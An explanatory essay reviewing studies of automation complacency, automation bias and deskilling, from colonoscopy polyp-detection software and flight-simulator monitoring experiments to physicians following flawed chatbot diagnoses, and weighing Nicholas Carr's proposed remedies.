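*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, examines whether experienced doctors lost an established skill after their centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. It compares colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four centres in Poland performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

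Before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent when they worked without it. The drop, measured across 1,443 examinations, was statistically significant.

This study comes much closer than the study of accountants to showing deskilling, but it had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software. The doctors examined different patients before and after its introduction, and something else at the centres, such as workload, could have changed in the same months. The lower detection rate also doesn't show what the doctors had lost. They may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have searched less carefully after getting used to the software's help. Testing the same doctors on recorded examinations, with plenty of time and a clear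 instruction to look for growths, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

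## Why do people miss the errors of machines they rely on?

If the doctors in the Polish study had lost no skill and were just searching less carefully, Carr would blame misplaced trust. Experiments by Raja Parasuraman, the psychologist Carr quotes on how automation changes work, confirm that people miss machines' errors, but they provide weaker evidence that misplaced trust is the cause.

### Watching the engine gauges

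In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple PC flight simulation in half-hour sessions. Their main task was to keep a drifting marker on target and manage the fuel supply by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

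The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. People noticed 82 percent of the system's failures when its reliability varied but only 33 percent when it was constant. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the system's reliability varied. The constant systems included poor ones as well as good ones, so predictability may have mattered more than quality.

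Real equipment fails much less often than the system in this experiment, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested people with a system that failed only once. Many of those who were also doing other tasks missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it if it came late in the session rather than early.

Experience doesn't seem to protect people. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The controllers performed better with the aid when it worked, but when it missed a conflict, they were worse at spotting it than when they had no aid. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the field in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts, including pilots, as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

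### Drifting attention or other work?

The people who had nothing to do except watch the gauges did best, although they should have done worst if boredom were the main cause. This counts against Carr's explanation, which is that attention drifts, as it did among the wartime radar operators.

Parasuraman and Manzey offer a different explanation in the review that Carr quotes. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Operators actively shift their attention to the manual tasks, which nobody else will do, and check the automated one less often. On this account, a pilot who is handling the radio and a change of route while the autopilot flies is at greater risk than one who is idly watching the screens.

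Carr's pilot may still be at risk. Parasuraman's sessions lasted half an hour and the failures came fairly often, whereas an airline pilot may go months without seeing one. Boredom could well matter more on a long, quiet flight, but that claim rests on the older research on vigilance, because Parasuraman's experiments tested busy operators.

The review also found only weak evidence that trust causes complacency. Few researchers had measured trust and checking independently, which is necessary to tell misplaced trust from lack of time.

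### Is "complacency" the right word?

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray raised a more basic objection. Nobody can watch everything at once, so a sensible operator looks at a reliable instrument only occasionally and will sometimes miss a fault. Suppose a fault shows for ten seconds and the operator glances at the gauge every twenty. She will miss about half the faults, though looking more often might make her neglect something more important. A missed fault therefore doesn't prove complacency unless researchers also show that she checked less often than she should have. Moray and Inagaki wrote in 2000, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

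*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* later took up this challenge by calculating how operators should divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was. Compared with that strategy, people in earlier experiments had monitored inefficiently when the automation's reliability was constant and high. This result depends on how the model weighs a missed fault against an extra glance, but it suggests that some operators really were checking too little.

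Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults, and recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis. People generally checked less than they needed to, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, doubted that complacency explains anything. They called it a folk model, meaning an everyday notion presented as science. If an investigator says a crew missed a warning because it was complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, the investigator has renamed the error without explaining it. They also argued that such notions are hard to disprove and easy to stretch to almost any accident.

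Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, mainly defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, three related concepts that the critics had attacked. They argued that researchers can use behaviour, physiological signals and questionnaires to measure each concept separately from how well a person performs. This is a good answer for laboratory work such as Bahner's, where the experimenters knew what people had looked at. It is less helpful for accident reports, and Carr's best-known cases are accidents. Investigators can rarely establish how often a dead pilot looked at an instrument, and it is even harder to establish how often he should have looked.

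### Following the machine's advice

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the concept of automation bias in the 1990s for people who use decision aids, which raise alerts or recommend actions but leave the decision to a person. Users can make an omission error, where they fail to act on a problem because the aid didn't flag it, or a commission error, where they follow the aid's wrong advice.

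Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested students in a simple flight simulation. Some had an aid that was usually right, while others relied on the instruments alone. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it missed the event 41 percent of the time. Students without the aid missed about 3 percent of the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, its users followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be completely reliable contradicted it.

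Professional pilots did no better in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, missing about 55 percent of the events that the automation failed to handle or report. All the pilots who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments looked normal. About two thirds of them later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. No group flew without the automation, so we can't tell how much of this the automation caused. But it is hard to explain the false memories by a lack of time to check. These pilots seem to have interpreted the other instruments to fit the warning.

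A later study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) partly supports Carr's emphasis on trust. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance, but commission errors partly to users' belief that the aid's judgement was better than their own. Parasuraman and Manzey put more weight on attention for both kinds of error. Trust may therefore better explain why someone follows bad advice than why a busy operator misses a failure the machine doesn't report.

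An experiment also supports Carr's example of the radiologist who skims the areas the software hasn't highlighted. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) compared mammogram readers who had computer-generated marks with similar readers who had none. Of the cancers the software failed to mark, readers without the software detected 46 percent and readers with it detected 21 percent. The researchers deliberately included many such cancers, so these figures don't show how many cancers readers miss in an ordinary clinic.

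### How often must the machine be right?

An aid can bias the people who use it and still leave them better off. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied pilots in a simulator dealing with ice on either the wings or the tail. The two problems require roughly opposite responses, so treating one as the other makes things worse. The pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases without an aid, 18.08 percent with correct advice, and 88.89 percent with wrong advice.

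Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it is right. If *p* is the share of cases in which its advice is correct, and the stall rates stay the same at every level of reliability, the expected stall rate with the aid is

18.08*p* + 88.89(1 − *p*).

This falls below 30 percent once *p* exceeds 58.89 ÷ 70.81, or about 83 percent.

| How often the advice is right | Expected stalls with the aid |
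|---|---|
| 70% | 39.3% |
| 80% | 32.2% |
| 83.2% | 30.0% |
| 90% | 25.2% |
| 99% | 18.8% |

The stall rates probably wouldn't stay the same, because pilots might check a nearly perfect aid less and so follow its rare mistakes more often. But they already stalled in almost nine out of ten cases when the advice was wrong, so that rate couldn't rise much. Even if they stalled every time the advice was wrong, the aid would still reduce stalls overall once it was right more than about 85 percent of the time, provided correct advice remained as useful as before.

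The calculation also shows why a few dramatic failures aren't enough to judge whether an aid is worth having. That also depends on how many stalls the aid prevents, which nobody investigates.

### Wrong advice from AI

Medical researchers have since run similar experiments with AI. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. They had to assign each image to a standard category that indicates how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of images that the radiologists rated correctly:

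| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the drop in accuracy may have come from harder images, since the study did not compare these results with readings of the same images without suggestions.

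In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from a chatbot's mistakes. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

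The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half the second group's recommendations were sound. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, each flawed recommendation lowered scores by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger. But every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

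The study also had no group of doctors working without AI. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a talk at a Saudi university, describes the comparison group as "unassisted", but those doctors had correct advice. The 14 points therefore measure the effect of bad advice compared with good advice, rather than with no advice.

Other research suggests that bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made their decisions significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

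Studies have also found large benefits. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan, who had also received AI training, that compared doctors with and without a language model. KAUST reports an improvement of 27.5 percentage points. A 2025 study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

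Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Many of the doctors who had the model must have ignored good advice or failed to get it. According to an August 2026 article in Medical Economics, about three quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithms even after learning the algorithms are more accurate. The article says experts do so most.

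People often accept wrong advice from computers, but they also often reject right advice, so too much trust doesn't fully explain these results. Telling doctors to be more sceptical could lead them to accept less wrong advice but also to reject more right advice.

### Would handing back control help?

Carr thinks software can counter complacency by returning control to people "at frequent but irregular intervals". He says they would stay engaged and keep learning because they might have to take over at any moment. He presents this as one of several simple remedies that psychologists have discovered.

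The closest experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy's *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), had encouraging results. Participants again watched an automated engine system while doing two manual tasks, this time over three half-hour sessions. Everyone detected few failures during the first 40 minutes with the automation. One group then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation was switched back on. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did this. Both groups afterwards caught significantly more failures than people whose engine task had stayed automated throughout.

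However, people took control only once, for a planned ten minutes. The experiment supports giving people some manual practice, but it did not test whether the practice should be frequent or unpredictably timed. It measured monitoring only for the rest of a short experiment, not over months of work, and did not test whether people kept their skills.

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tried switching control more often. They used students' brain activity to decide when a tracking task should change between automatic and manual. Each of these students had a counterpart who received the same switches, regardless of the counterpart's own brain activity. The two groups performed about equally well, though students prone to complacency had better awareness of the situation when their own brain signals controlled the timing.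 The result suggests that elaborate methods of choosing when to switch may add little. It doesn't count against Carr's proposal, because both groups regularly got control back.

In a second experiment, students could press a button to turn the automation on for ten seconds. They managed resources less well than students who could not choose the timing, and found the work more demanding, because they also had to decide when to hand over the task. In a real cockpit, control might return to the pilot at a bad moment, so a system that returned it at irregular times would still have to avoid the busiest parts of a flight.

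Carr's second remedy is to limit automation so that people do challenging work instead of just observing. This might preserve their skills, but it could make monitoring worse. In the 1993 experiment, people missed failures precisely when they also had two demanding manual tasks to do. In the 1996 experiment, practice at the task the machine normally handled helped. Giving pilots more work on other tasks may therefore lead them to look at the autopilot less.

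He also suggests building in educational routines that make users repeat difficult tasks. The experiments on monitoring don't test this, but it somewhat resembles the training that Bahner and her colleagues tried, in which some participants experienced the aid's failures. Those participants checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not always enough.

None of this is easy to apply to a doctor with a chatbot, because she already has control and makes the final decision. A comparable remedy might be to have her diagnose some patients without the chatbot, or write down her own diagnosis before seeing its answer. Accountability may also help. Skitka and her colleagues found in a 2000 study that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey say that instruction alone cannot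 prevent automation bias.

Carr leaves open how much manual work people should do. Jacobs's review of his book, *The View from the Glass Cage*, asks how far back pilots should go, since the earliest ones flew without instruments. The experiments don't yet show how much manual flying airline pilots need. Ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring in a laboratory, but a captain who takes the controls for ten minutes on a calm day may learn little about recovering from a stall in a storm.
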